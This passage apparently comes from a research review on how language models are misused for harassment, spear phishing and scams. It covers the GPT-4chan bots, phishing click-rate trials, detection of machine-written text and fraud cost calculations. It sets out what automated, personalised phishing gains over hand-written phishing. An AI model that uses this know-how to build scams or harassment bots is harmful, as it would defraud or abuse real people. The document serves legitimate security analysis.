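A generator is closer to a complete tool for harassment than for fraud, because in harassment the message itself does the damage. But abuse is also easy to write by hand, since anyone can type an insult in a few seconds and send it fifty times. A generator adds more when one person wants to look like a crowd, because fifty different messages are easier to mistake for the work of fifty people than fifty copies of the same one.

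Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, showed this in 2022. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for racism and conspiracy theories. The posts came from the same public archive that Zhang and colleagues later drew on for their hateful speakers. He named the model GPT-4chan and connected it to bots that posted on the board without revealing that they were automated.

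Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, reports that Kilcher trained his bots on 134.5 million posts. The ten bots then posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything on the board. Some users suspected a government agent or a team of people, while others rejected the idea of a bot because the replies didn't read like one. The volume of posts and a technical flaw exposed the bots. They had learned from users who posted pictures without words, but they couldn't post pictures, so they posted empty messages.

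The bots also stood out because their posts appeared to come from one place, the Seychelles, even though the model could imitate many different people. Kilcher later said that users had wondered why somebody from there was posting in every thread.

Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. He had contacted the company first, but its feature for restricting access to a model wasn't ready. After researchers complained, Hugging Face rushed that feature out, and soon afterwards it disabled access to GPT-4chan. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

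Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent, on a forum with many underage users. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning it.

Kilcher answered that nobody had produced a concrete example of harm. He also said he had not made such bots much easier to build, because he had kept the posting code private, most websites require a login, and even 4chan had blocked him. The Gradient replied that he had still released the trained model, the code for running it and an outline of how he had made it. These are the first several steps towards a hate speech bot, and a programmer who knew nothing about AI would find them hard.

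Both arguments have some force, because they concern different tasks, writing hateful text and posting it. Kilcher was right that posting was a separate obstacle, and a harasser today would still have to deal with logins and blocking. But a ready-made hateful model did save work in 2022, since his own project had taken about three months. The saving would be smaller now, because the downloadable models in PersonaHate wrote hateful text without being fine-tuned to do so.

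GPT-4chan was not built to train detectors, though The Gradient acknowledged that researchers could use it that way. The magazine listed four earlier projects that had generated hate speech for detection research, including the 2020 study by Wullach and colleagues, and noted that none had released a model trained to write it. It thought it obvious that academics did not account for GPT-4chan's 1,400 downloads, but offered no evidence of who did. Neither The Gradient nor Mellor records any harassment with a downloaded copy, but both were writing within weeks of the release, so we can't infer much about what happened later.

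### Targeted social engineering

A spear phishing email depends on facts about its target, such as who their manager is or which supplier they expect to pay. Neither a generator trained on bulk phishing nor a general-purpose model has these facts, so the attacker has to find them or use a program that can search public profiles.

Language models can also make up the missing details. Chen and colleagues call for a controlled comparison of emails with real details, invented details and no details, because it is still unclear whether invention saves an attacker any research. It probably does not always do so. An email about an overdue invoice from a made-up supplier may convince a volunteer in an experiment, but it is less likely to convince an accountant who knows that the company has never had such a supplier.

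Writing is probably a small part of the work for a fluent attacker with a single target. It can be the main obstacle for an attacker who doesn't speak the target's language, but a general-purpose model already removes it. An augmentation generator would add little unless its seed material included information about real people.

Some attacks continue after the first message, so the attacker has to answer questions without contradicting the story. Here too, a general-purpose chat model is more useful than a generator such as PEEK, which writes single emails.

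### Mass-market fraud

A scammer can send the same text to a million people, so even a message that took all day to write requires almost no work per recipient. Most such scams don't need a thousand different phishing emails, although variety helps somewhat because identical copies are easier to block. Reaching all those people and getting money from the few who respond takes more work than writing the message.

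Text still matters at two stages of a scam. A better opening message may persuade more people to respond, which is what worried Welsh and Edwards. The scammer then has to reply to each person individually, and can't write all of those replies in advance.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, studied the second task by having language models talk to each other. Eight models took turns as scammer and target in 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns, in English and Chinese, covering ten common types of fraud. The scammer reached its goal in only 4.1% to 5.4% of conversations, and the target identified the scam in about a third. Many of the others reached the turn limit without either outcome. The rest ended early, mostly because they triggered a model's safety rules.

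Yuan and colleagues warn against reading these figures as success rates for real scams. A simulated target has no money to lose and does not get lonely, so real success rates could be higher or lower. The researchers also chose models that would comply and left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused at the first turn.

The transcripts would be of limited use to a scammer because the researchers required placeholders instead of real account details, links, verification codes and sums of money. Anyone who copied a conversation would have to supply the details needed to take a victim's money.

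### Does a good training generator make a good attack generator?

A defensive generator could be misused because phishers want the same realistic emails that detectors need for training. PEEK is trained to make its emails resemble real phishing, whoever ends up using them. Chen and colleagues' review lists PEEK among the ways of generating phishing, along with an earlier project that wrote adversarial emails to test detectors and one that enlarged a training set of fraudulent text messages. The review groups methods by how they control the model, so defensive and criminal uses of the same technique appear together.

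A training set needs variety and correct labels, which don't always make a message more effective at harassing or deceiving someone. Most of PersonaHate's output was harmless and of no use to a harasser, partly by design, because a detector needs harmless examples too. Casula and Tonelli's texts were unrealistic but still trained a useful detector, so a generator can be good for training even when its output is nearly useless for deception.

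PEEK's last filter keeps emails that ChatGPT readily identifies as phishing. These make good training examples because their labels are probably right, but being easy to identify makes them less useful to a phisher. Someone could build a loop that rewards a different quality, and some of the studies in the review do select for emails that detectors miss. But evading a detector would only show that an email could reach an inbox, not that the recipient would believe it.

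Researchers seldom measure whether recipients would act on a generated message. Chen and colleagues tested PEEK's emails for coherence, fluency, variety, persuasion techniques and their effect on detectors. They found that the emails used less urgent language than existing phishing emails, and suggested that this might make recipients less wary. That is plausible, but none of these tests measured how recipients would respond.

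The review found that most studies of generation check whether the output looks like plausible phishing, while fewer measure whether people click, give away information or pay. Studies of automated pipelines also rarely compare them with a single request to the same kind of model. So it isn't known whether the elaborate loop in a system like PEEK would help a criminal deceive more people or only produce more emails.

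The uncertainty about how well the fraud emails would work is only mildly reassuring. The published tests don't rule out that they would work well, and although researchers can't defraud people to see which message works, criminals can learn from the responses they get. The uncertainty matters less for harassment, because an abusive message only has to reach its target, not persuade them.

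## Can people recognise machine-written abuse and fraud, and do they act on it?

Most people can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a short message. Some people who often use language models for writing can tell very well, at least with full-length articles. That skill is of limited use against fraud, because people also write fraudulent emails and use language models to write honest ones. Whether people act on a fraudulent message seems to depend more on how well it fits their situation than on whether a machine wrote it. In the most widely quoted trial, about half of the recipients clicked the link in a targeted phishing email, whether a language model or a human expert had written it, but each group had only about 25 people.

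### Authorship, deception and compliance

Whether a machine wrote a message, whether the message is a trick, and whether the recipient does what it asks are three separate questions, though people often treat them as one. For example, a gardening club's secretary might use a chatbot to write an honest reminder about subscriptions, while a dishonest trader might type out an advert for non-existent gnomes himself. One member might suspect the advert but click on it out of curiosity, and another might believe it but ignore it because she doesn't want any more gnomes.

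Spotting machine-written text, even perfectly, would be a poor test for fraud. Suppose language models wrote 300 of 1,000 emails, including all ten fraudulent ones. A reader who rejected everything machine-written would catch all the fraud but also reject 290 honest emails, so only 3.3% of the rejected emails would be fraudulent. That share would fall further as more honest people used chatbots to write their emails.

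Chen and colleagues point out in their review that people who recognise phishing may still click, give away information or pay.

Whether a machine wrote a message matters more for harassment than for fraud. Someone who realises that one program wrote fifty hostile messages knows that fifty different people aren't attacking them. That might make the messages easier to bear, though the studies below don't test this.

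### Did a machine write it?

Early research suggested that people cannot reliably recognise machine-written text. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues asked untrained readers to tell GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from human ones, and the readers did no better than chance. Brief training helped very little. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found much the same in 2023 with self-descriptions like those on dating and job sites. Their readers took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but language models use all of these too.

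Practice can make a large difference to how well people recognise machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took articles from eight American publications and had a language model write a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle. Freelance readers then judged 60 articles, half of them generated by GPT-4o.

| Readers | Generated articles they caught | Human articles they wrongly accused | Average confidence, out of 5 |
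|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used language models for writing | 56.7% | 51.7% | 4.03 |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | 4.0% | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers scored close to chance but were nearly as confident as the experienced ones. Nobody had trained the experienced readers or told them which answers were wrong.

Those five readers then judged four more sets, which included articles from other models and articles that the researchers had altered to hide their origin. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article out of 300. Individual readers were less reliable. One caught 16.7% of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer model, and none of the disguised ones. Another wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles in one set as machine-written. Someone reading email at home judges it alone, so the majority figure overstates what a single experienced reader can do.

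Inexperienced readers took any unusual word as a sign of a machine, whereas experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and also noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Dull repetition was one useful sign of a human author, since journalists keep writing "says" while models vary it with "notes" and "explains".

This skill may not carry over to abuse and fraud. The articles ran to as many as 1,000 words, long enough for a model's habits to show. Readers spent four to eight minutes on each one, judging by the two dollars Russell and colleagues paid per article and the hourly rates they report, and few people study a text message for that long. The group also had only five members, one outstanding reader and four others recruited for their similar habits, so the experiment shows that some frequent users are very good at this but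 not how common they are.

Short messages contain much less evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote them. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, asked 25 volunteers for details such as their job, hobbies and something they had recently posted online. GPT-4 and a group of students then wrote fake text messages to each volunteer from the same instructions. Each volunteer read twelve printed messages, six from each source, and marked those they thought a machine had written.

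They were right 156 times out of 300, or 52.0%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 44.6% to 59.3%, so the result is consistent with guessing. Twelve of the 25 indicated that they were unsure, and several described their answers as a gut feeling.

The volunteers could have done much better by looking for emojis, which appeared in 66% of GPT-4's messages and only 2% of the students'. Anyone who marked messages containing emojis as machine-written and the rest as human-written would have been right about 82% of the time. Only five volunteers mentioned emojis as a clue, and three of them took emojis as a sign of a human because they weren't sure that AI could use them. One of those three also thought that messages pressing for immediate action must come from people, because AI couldn't do that. The emoji rule would be useless elsewhere,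 since it depends on how one model responded to one set of instructions. But the result supports the explanation suggested by Russell's experiment, that inexperienced people fail partly because they don't know how a model tends to write, and not only because the text lacks clues.

There is one similar test of hate speech, in the appendix to PersonaHate. Zhang and colleagues mixed generated texts with real posts from HateXplain and asked annotators which ones a machine had written. The annotators judged 77.5% of the real posts to be human-written, and would have judged about the same share of the generated texts to be human-written if they couldn't tell the two apart. The actual share for generated texts was 59.0%. The annotators tended to answer "human" for both kinds of text, and they were right 59.2% of the time overall, only slightly better than guessing.

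The annotators also rated the generated texts as slightly less natural than the real posts, at 4.06 out of 5 against 4.47. Some of the difference may come from the kind of text, because the generated texts in PersonaHate are monologues and the real ones in HateXplain are social media posts. Annotators could have scored above chance by noticing which texts looked like posts, and they might have done worse if the generated texts had looked like posts too.

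### Is it deceptive?

People used to recognise many phishing messages by their spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing. A language model writes fluently unless asked not to, so these clues disappear. Personal detail also gives readers a reason to trust a message, because they assume that a sender who knows about their work or recent holiday has some real connection with them.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models write phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They picked 35 of these emails to compare with 35 real phishing emails from a collection run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Seventy participants each read three phishing emails, either all generated or all real, plus two harmless ones, and rated how suspicious each email seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

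| Participants who saw | Suspicion of the phishing emails | Suspicion of the harmless emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

People who saw real phishing could clearly tell it from the harmless emails, but those who saw generated phishing found it, if anything, slightly less suspicious than the harmless emails.

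This result is striking, but several features of the study exaggerate it. The harmless emails came from the archives of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Office email from that era can look odd to a stranger, so it sets a low standard for trustworthiness. The real phishing emails came from a collection of reported phishing, so someone had already recognised them as fraudulent. The most convincing frauds may never reach such a collection.

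The real emails also don't seem to have been very personal. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used language models to pick out the spear phishing, defined as targeted and personalised, from the collection. But when they used models to rate the quality of the selected emails, only 8.6% were rated as personalised, compared with 75% to 92% of the generated ones, so most of the supposed spear phishing was probably ordinary phishing. The experiment shows that tailored, fluent emails arouse less suspicion than mostly untailored, often clumsy ones, but it doesn't show that machines write better spear phishing than skilled people do.

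Participants found the generated emails less suspicious when they seemed more personal (correlation −0.49) and when the sender seemed more credible (−0.44). Seven of the ten most suspicious generated emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. Almost all of the generated emails were fluent, so differences in spelling can't explain this pattern, and personal detail probably matters in its own right.

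The participants did not know the people the emails addressed, however, so they could judge whether an email looked personal but not whether it was true, as a real recipient could. The generated emails typically contained 17 to 50 names of people, places, organisations and the like. Only one or two details came from the target's own posts, and the models had invented most of the rest.

Francia's volunteers did read messages about themselves, and their comments show that personal detail helps a fraudster only when it is right or when the recipient can't easily tell that it is wrong. Seventeen of the 25 said that relevant details made some messages more convincing, and the same number said that wrong, vague or irrelevant details made others suspicious. One noticed that a message mentioned a colleague called Mike, though nobody of that name worked there. Another was suspicious of an offer on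 a hiking trail that was free to use.

The volunteers also looked at the sender and the link. Seventeen distrusted a sender who was unfamiliar or didn't sound right, such as a boss who introduced himself by name to his own employee. Several asked how a company could have got their phone number. These checks work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the message. The volunteers judged links less reliably. Two felt safer when an address began with "https", which shows only that the connection is encrypted, as it can be on a fraudulent website.

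Two participants said a warning about their account would make them click at once to fix the problem, but most of the others who mentioned urgency treated it as a reason for suspicion. A fraudster who sends the same alarming message to everyone will therefore deceive some people and make others suspicious.

### Does the reader comply?

Before learning that AI was involved, Francia's volunteers ranked their messages from most to least tempting and marked the point above which they would click. They placed 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students' messages above that point. The difference is 6.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's, so the study doesn't establish which source was more persuasive.

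The contest wasn't demanding for GPT-4, because the students had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages each, in return for extra credit. The researchers also put generic shortened links into student messages that had only a placeholder for a link. Ten volunteers said they were wary of shortened links, so this may have reduced clicks on those messages.

The topic of a message made a clearer difference than its author. Volunteers said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about something they had posted. However, they were sorting pieces of paper with an interviewer present, and people may behave differently when a message arrives on their phone on a busy day.

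*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that sent people real emails and counted their clicks. The researchers recruited 101 participants through university flyers and mailing lists, offering a five-dollar gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the study had recorded their clicks. A university ethics board had approved the deception.

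The researchers assigned the participants at random to four groups:

- The control group received an adapted piece of ordinary spam. The researchers had toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it, and it mentioned a research seminar.
- The second group received an email by human experts, who applied published advice on persuasion. It invited students from any field to become research assistants, and everyone in the group got the same text.
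- For the third group, a program searched the web for each person, compiled a profile, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an individual email and sent it, all without human help.
- The fourth group's emails came from the same program, but a person could correct the profile or the text before the email went out.

The web search produced accurate and useful profiles in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. In the fourth group, people changed the text of 48% of the emails, but three quarters of those changes were small, such as replacing a word or two.

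The table gives the click rates. The click counts are whole numbers that match the published percentages and the total of 101 participants. The intervals come from Wilson's method, a standard calculation that works well for small groups.

| Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
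| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The automated emails clearly did better than the control, by 42 percentage points (interval about 17 to 61). The ratio of the two click rates, about 4.7, is much less certain because only three people in the control group clicked. The data are compatible with any ratio from 1.5 to 14, and if one more person in the control group had clicked, the ratio would have been 3.5.

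The finding that the automated emails matched the experts' is even weaker. The two rates are almost identical, but the interval for the difference extends about 26 percentage points in either direction. The program could be considerably better or worse than the experts, and a trial of this size could easily miss the difference. Heiding and colleagues had planned for around 100 to 125 participants because they expected a large effect, which was reasonable for the comparison with spam. They would have needed nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two kinds of tailored email.

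The experts wrote one email for everybody, while the program wrote to each person individually, so the trial doesn't show that Claude writes as persuasively as an expert who has the same facts about the recipient. The experts also had an advantage, because their email offered a paid research post, which appeals to many people at a university. The researchers doubted that a single email would do so well with a larger and more varied audience.

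Participants' explanations suggest that personalisation mattered. About 40% of those who answered in the two automated groups said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Participants rated the wording and layout of the automated and expert emails as equally trustworthy. The sender's address was the most common reason for suspicion.

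Click rates outside the trial could be higher or lower. The participants were expecting emails related to their field, which probably made them less wary. But only 60 of the 101 showed any activity, either by claiming their gift card within a week or by clicking. Some of the others may never have opened the email, in which case the click rate among people who read it was higher than the rate in the table.

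A click also doesn't show that someone would have lost money. The link led to a survey, and the trial didn't test whether anyone would have typed in a password or paid a bill. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often phishing clicks lead to successful fraud, so they based their profit estimates on legitimate marketing, where typically 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. At that rate, the 14 clicks on automated emails would lead to an average of about 0.33 successful frauds. The true rate for phishing could be very different.

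### The "54% against 12%" in industry reports

These two click rates are now often quoted in writing about AI and crime. Microsoft's summary of its 2025 Digital Defense Report gives them as 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeated them, along with an estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

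All three numbers appear in the abstract of Heiding's paper, which came out the year before. This doesn't prove that the trial is the source, but it very probably is, because another study would be very unlikely to arrive at the same three figures. A widely quoted fact about phishing in general therefore seems to rest on two groups of 26 people, most of them connected with universities, and on three clicks in one of those groups.

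PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* also misstates what the figure compares. Its headline contrasts AI phishing with "human ones", but in the trial, the most successful human-written emails had the same 54% click rate as the AI emails. The 4.5x comes from comparing that rate with the 12% for lightly adapted spam. A fairer headline would say that people click on targeted phishing far more often than on ordinary spam.

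In their review, Chen and colleagues cite the same pair of figures as industry evidence about phishing "operations" and "campaigns". The figures seem to have passed from an academic experiment into company reports and then back into the academic literature, where they look like independent confirmation of that experiment.

### What other trials add

Personal details made phishing more effective even before language models. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which using information from people's social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. Francia and colleagues mention an early project that trained a neural network on social media posts and reported success rates of 30% to 66%. Rates above 50% are therefore not new, but a program can now find the details and write the email without human help.

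Language models have probably become better at writing effective phishing emails. Chen and colleagues list a 2023 study in which human-written phishing emails worked better than those of a GPT model, and Heiding and colleagues say that other studies from that year found that models needed human help to match experts. Francia and colleagues report that later research in a large organisation found generated emails as effective as those written by professional communicators. However, these studies used different people, messages and measures, so their click rates are not directly comparable.

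In 2025, Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. That is much lower than the 54% in Heiding's first trial and close to the 12% for the control emails in 2024. Phishing emails written by a language model therefore don't always get a click rate near 54%. The emails and recruitment also differed between the two trials, so the lower rate doesn't show that older people are harder to fool.

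Conversations may give a machine more of an advantage than single emails do. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 study of romance scams, had people chat over an extended period with both human operators and a language model, without telling them that one partner was a machine. They reported more trust in the model, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The study was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result is very different from the roughly 5% in Yuan and colleagues' simulations, which supports their warning about simulated targets.

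Phone calls provide the clearest evidence that awareness of the risk isn't enough to protect people. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model held live, personalised phone conversations with participants. About half disclosed sensitive information. Even with a clear warning about the risk, about a third did.

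## What does cheap text change, and what misuse has been recorded?

Cheap text helps a fraudster most when each message has to be different and each victim pays fairly little. It matters less when everyone gets the same message, because writing was never much of the cost, or when a single victim might pay $50,000, because that already justifies half an hour of writing. Harassers benefit more directly, since they need neither a reply nor a payment. Criminals do use language models to write, and one study estimated that a model had written about half the spam it examined from April 2025. Nobody has a good measure of how much extra harm this has caused.

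### The fraudster's sum

A fraudster's profit depends on a short calculation:

Profit = messages sent × (response rate × average takings − cost per message) − fixed costs

The response rate here is the share of recipients who end up paying. Suppose the gardening club's dishonest trader advertises gnomes that don't exist. He spends an hour, which he values at $15, writing the advert, then sends it to 10,000 people at a cent each. If one person in 1,000 pays $20, he takes in $200. After subtracting $100 for sending and $15 for his hour, he makes $85.

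If a language model writes the advert for free, the scammer's profit rises to $100. If a better advert persuades twice as many people to pay, it rises to $285. If spam filters block half the messages, he loses $15. Profit from a bulk scam like this one therefore depends much more on whether the text is persuasive and gets delivered than on how much it cost to write.

If he instead writes to each person individually, at ten minutes a message, the writing costs $2.50 per recipient, and about one person in eight would have to buy a gnome for him to break even. A language model that writes each message for a few cents makes the scheme possible.

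### Real costs and click rates

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) do a fuller version of this calculation in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of their 2024 trial. They assume that a successful fraud brings in $136, an industry estimate. Each automated email costs about four cents to research and write and one cent to send. Building the system takes 260 hours, which they value at $16,120.

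The paper assumes that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, the rate in legitimate marketing, with a low case of 0.6% and a high case of 7.9%. At the 54% click rate from its trial, the middle case gives average takings of $1.72 per email. A fraudster whose time is worth $2.25 an hour, the paper's figure for the global average wage, would break even after 9,878 targets in the middle case, 45,860 in the low case and 2,832 in the high case.

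The comparison with human phishers is less convincing. The model counts 30 minutes of expert time for every email, although the experts wrote only one for their whole group. If that half hour is counted only once, their email is about as profitable as the automated ones and doesn't require a $16,120 system. The widely repeated estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable comes from this model, so it depends on counting the half hour repeatedly. Automation does have an advantage when one email won't suit everybody.

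A larger field test gives more realistic click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing awareness training. For the tailored emails, a program searched the web for each person's email address, and language models running on the researchers' own machines summarised the results and wrote a message. The researchers also sent generic emails and hand-tailored ones.

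The table combines their click rates with Heiding's figures for takings, sending costs and wages, and the middle payment rate. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of machine tailoring at about three cents an email. For tailoring by hand, the table uses the 34 minutes per target that Heiding and colleagues measured when they researched four people and wrote the emails themselves.

| Email | Click rate | Takings per email | Cost per email | Profit per email |
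|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text for everyone | 3.9% | 12.5 cents | 1 cent | 11.5 cents |
| Tailored by machine | 10.0% | 32.0 cents | 4 cents | 28.0 cents |
| Tailored by hand | 24.2% | 77.3 cents | 127 cents | −50 cents |

Cheap text changes fraud that relies on tailored emails the most. The emails that people tailored by hand got by far the most clicks, but they would lose money even with labor at $2.25 an hour. The machine-tailored ones would make more than twice as much per email as generic ones.

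The table leaves out the $16,120 cost of building the system. With that included, a fraudster would need about 58,000 targets to break even, and about 98,000 before machine tailoring became more profitable than sending everyone the same text. Those numbers are much higher than Heiding's because a 10% click rate brings in far less than a 54% one. But the 260-hour figure for building the system comes from 2024, and a fraudster with a current coding agent could probably build it much faster.

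The result changes again if each successful fraud brings in $50,000. Tailoring by hand would then earn the most per target, even if clicks led to payment a hundred times less often than the table assumes. A fraudster with a short list of rich companies would gain little from automation that saved him half an hour on each. If the list were long, he wouldn't have time to tailor every message by hand, and automation would let him reach the remaining companies.

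### Delivery, conversation and cashing out

The figures in the table also hold only if the emails arrive. If filters blocked nine in ten, machine-tailored emails would bring in 3.2 cents each but cost four cents, so the fraudster would lose money on them. Generic emails would still make a profit of a quarter of a cent each, because they cost so little to send.

Heiding and colleagues do not count the labour needed to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. On their middle figures, a click is worth $3.20 on average. A fraudster who values an hour at $2.25 can therefore spend up to 85 minutes on each person who clicks before losing money. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, the limit is five and a half minutes. Automating the conversation therefore saves more where labour is expensive than in scams that already rely on very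 cheap labour.

The amount of money a fraudster can collect may be capped, and better text doesn't raise that cap. Suppose banks close his accounts after 50 payments of $136, which total $6,800. He would reach that limit after about 21,000 machine-tailored emails or about 55,000 generic ones. The tailored emails get him there sooner, but he then needs new accounts to collect more.

Profits may also fall as more people take up phishing. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits in their model may be temporary, because targets would grow warier and defences would improve. They also cite a 2016 simulation by Konradt and colleagues, which suggested that phishing was generally so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would do it.

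### Why some scams are hard to believe

Many scam emails tell stories that almost nobody believes, such as one about a stranger in West Africa with a fortune to share. Cormac Herley (2012) argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that the implausible story is useful to the scammer. A cheap, fluent text generator could easily write a more plausible one.

In Herley's analysis, a scammer has the same problem as a detector. The scammer wants to find the few people who will pay, and everyone who replies but never pays is a false alarm that takes up time. When potential victims are rare, false alarms can use up all the profit. If potential victims become ten times rarer, the number the scammer finds can fall by a factor of a thousand. A far-fetched story helps because sceptical people ignore it, so those who reply are more likely to pay.

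The following numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works and what automation might do to it. Each payment is $500.

| | Plausible story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 10 | 5 |
| Takings | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $10 | −$5,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs 10 cents | $4,900 | $2,495 |

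The far-fetched story earns more when a person has to handle the replies, even though it loses half the victims, but the plausible story earns almost twice as much as the far-fetched one when a language model handles them for 10 cents each. With these numbers, the plausible story earns more once a conversation costs less than about $2.63.

So automated conversation weakens Herley's argument if it works, and the small romance scam study described earlier suggests that it can. In that study, people complied with a language model's request more often than with a human operator's. But a plausible story also attracts more sceptical people, some of whom will report the scammer's account to a platform or bank. If accounts are hard to replace, the scammer still has a reason to deter those people.

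In a study of real malicious email, attackers were mainly using AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and were not changing their strategies, according to its lead author, quoted by Columbia Engineering. This is some evidence against an extension of Herley's idea, which suggests that scammers leave spelling mistakes in to put off careful readers. If the mistakes had been helping, scammers would have had little reason to remove them. The study also shows little sign so far of the shift towards new kinds of scam that automated conversation might allow.

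### Does AI cut the cost of phishing by 95%?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95%. It attributed the figure to "one academic study", which it did not name.

The most likely source is a Harvard Business Review article, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*. In it, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) wrote that automating the whole phishing process reduces costs by more than 95%, with equal or greater success. They attributed this to their own new research, but the article includes no calculation.

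An academic paper from two months earlier contains a calculation that would produce such a figure. Heiding et al. (2024), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, estimated the cost of sending tailored phishing emails to 112 people. They allowed 590 minutes for doing it by hand, which comes to $339.74 at the average American wage, and 15 minutes for doing it automatically, which comes to $8.64, a saving of 97.5%.

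The 590 minutes is based on how long participants took to fill in a survey about themselves, which the researchers used in place of measuring an attacker's research time. The 15 minutes was an estimate for a system they planned to test in a later study. They also assumed that the system's emails would succeed as often as the best ones in their experiment, and that running it would cost almost nothing.

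The same team later measured how long the work took. By hand, each target took about 34 minutes. When a program did the research and writing and a person checked the result, each took 2 minutes and 41 seconds of human time, or 92% less. The conclusion of the 2026 paper describes this as a 92% reduction in costs, but the figure is a reduction in human time, measured for the version with a human check.

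The original claim may understate the saving on research and writing. The fully automated emails cost about four cents each, compared with $1.26 for 34 minutes of work at the low wage and $19.36 at the American wage, which are savings of about 97% and 99.8%. But these savings apply only to preparing a tailored email, which is one part of the cost of phishing. If preparation made up a fifth of a fraudster's spending, cutting it by 95% would reduce the total by 19%.

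### Harassment needs no reply

In the machine-tailored example above, more than 99.7% of the emails earn nothing. A harassing message, however, does harm even if nobody answers it. Harm therefore increases with the number of messages that get through, although the hundredth probably adds less than the first.

PersonaHate's costs give a good idea of the price of hateful text. Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 in fees and 40 processor hours on 791,283 texts, 109,788 of them hateful. They don't price the processor time, so the middle row of this table assumes $2 an hour, and the other rows show how much that assumption matters.

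| Assumed price per processor hour | Total cost | Cost per text | Cost per hateful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $160 | 0.020 cents | 0.15 cents |
| $2 | $200 | 0.025 cents | 0.18 cents |
| $4 | $280 | 0.035 cents | 0.26 cents |

These figures exclude the cost of labelling, which was mostly fees for the judge models. A researcher needs accurate labels, but a harasser could skip labelling and send all the text, or just skim it first.

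A harasser would also have no reason to use the commercial models, which cost roughly two cents per hateful text. With the downloadable models, at $2 an hour, each text cost less than a tenth of a cent. For comparison, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that a spear phishing email cost 0.2 to 0.4 cents to generate, not counting the work of collecting facts about the target.

Abuse was already cheap, so text generators save abusers little money, but they save more time. If someone needs 20 seconds to type a nasty message, a thousand different messages would take about five and a half hours. At PersonaHate's rate, one processor would produce a thousand hateful texts in about 23 minutes, without anyone typing. If the target needs five seconds to read and delete each message, a thousand would still take nearly an hour and a half.

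This calculation exaggerates what a harasser could do in practice. Platforms limit how fast an account can post, targets can block accounts, and a harasser could already paste the same insult a thousand times without a generator. The generator mainly helps someone trying to look like many different people, as GPT-4chan's bots did.

### Fraud in real mail

Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign in which criminals probably used AI. Between August 3 and 5, 2026, Microsoft detected more than a million fraudulent emails, about 88% of them to users in the United States. The emails went to accounts departments and appeared to come from the chief executive or another senior manager of the recipient's employer. They asked for a bank transfer of nearly $50,000 to pay for business software, and included a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow and a made-up conversation between executives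 at ServiceNow and the recipient's employer.

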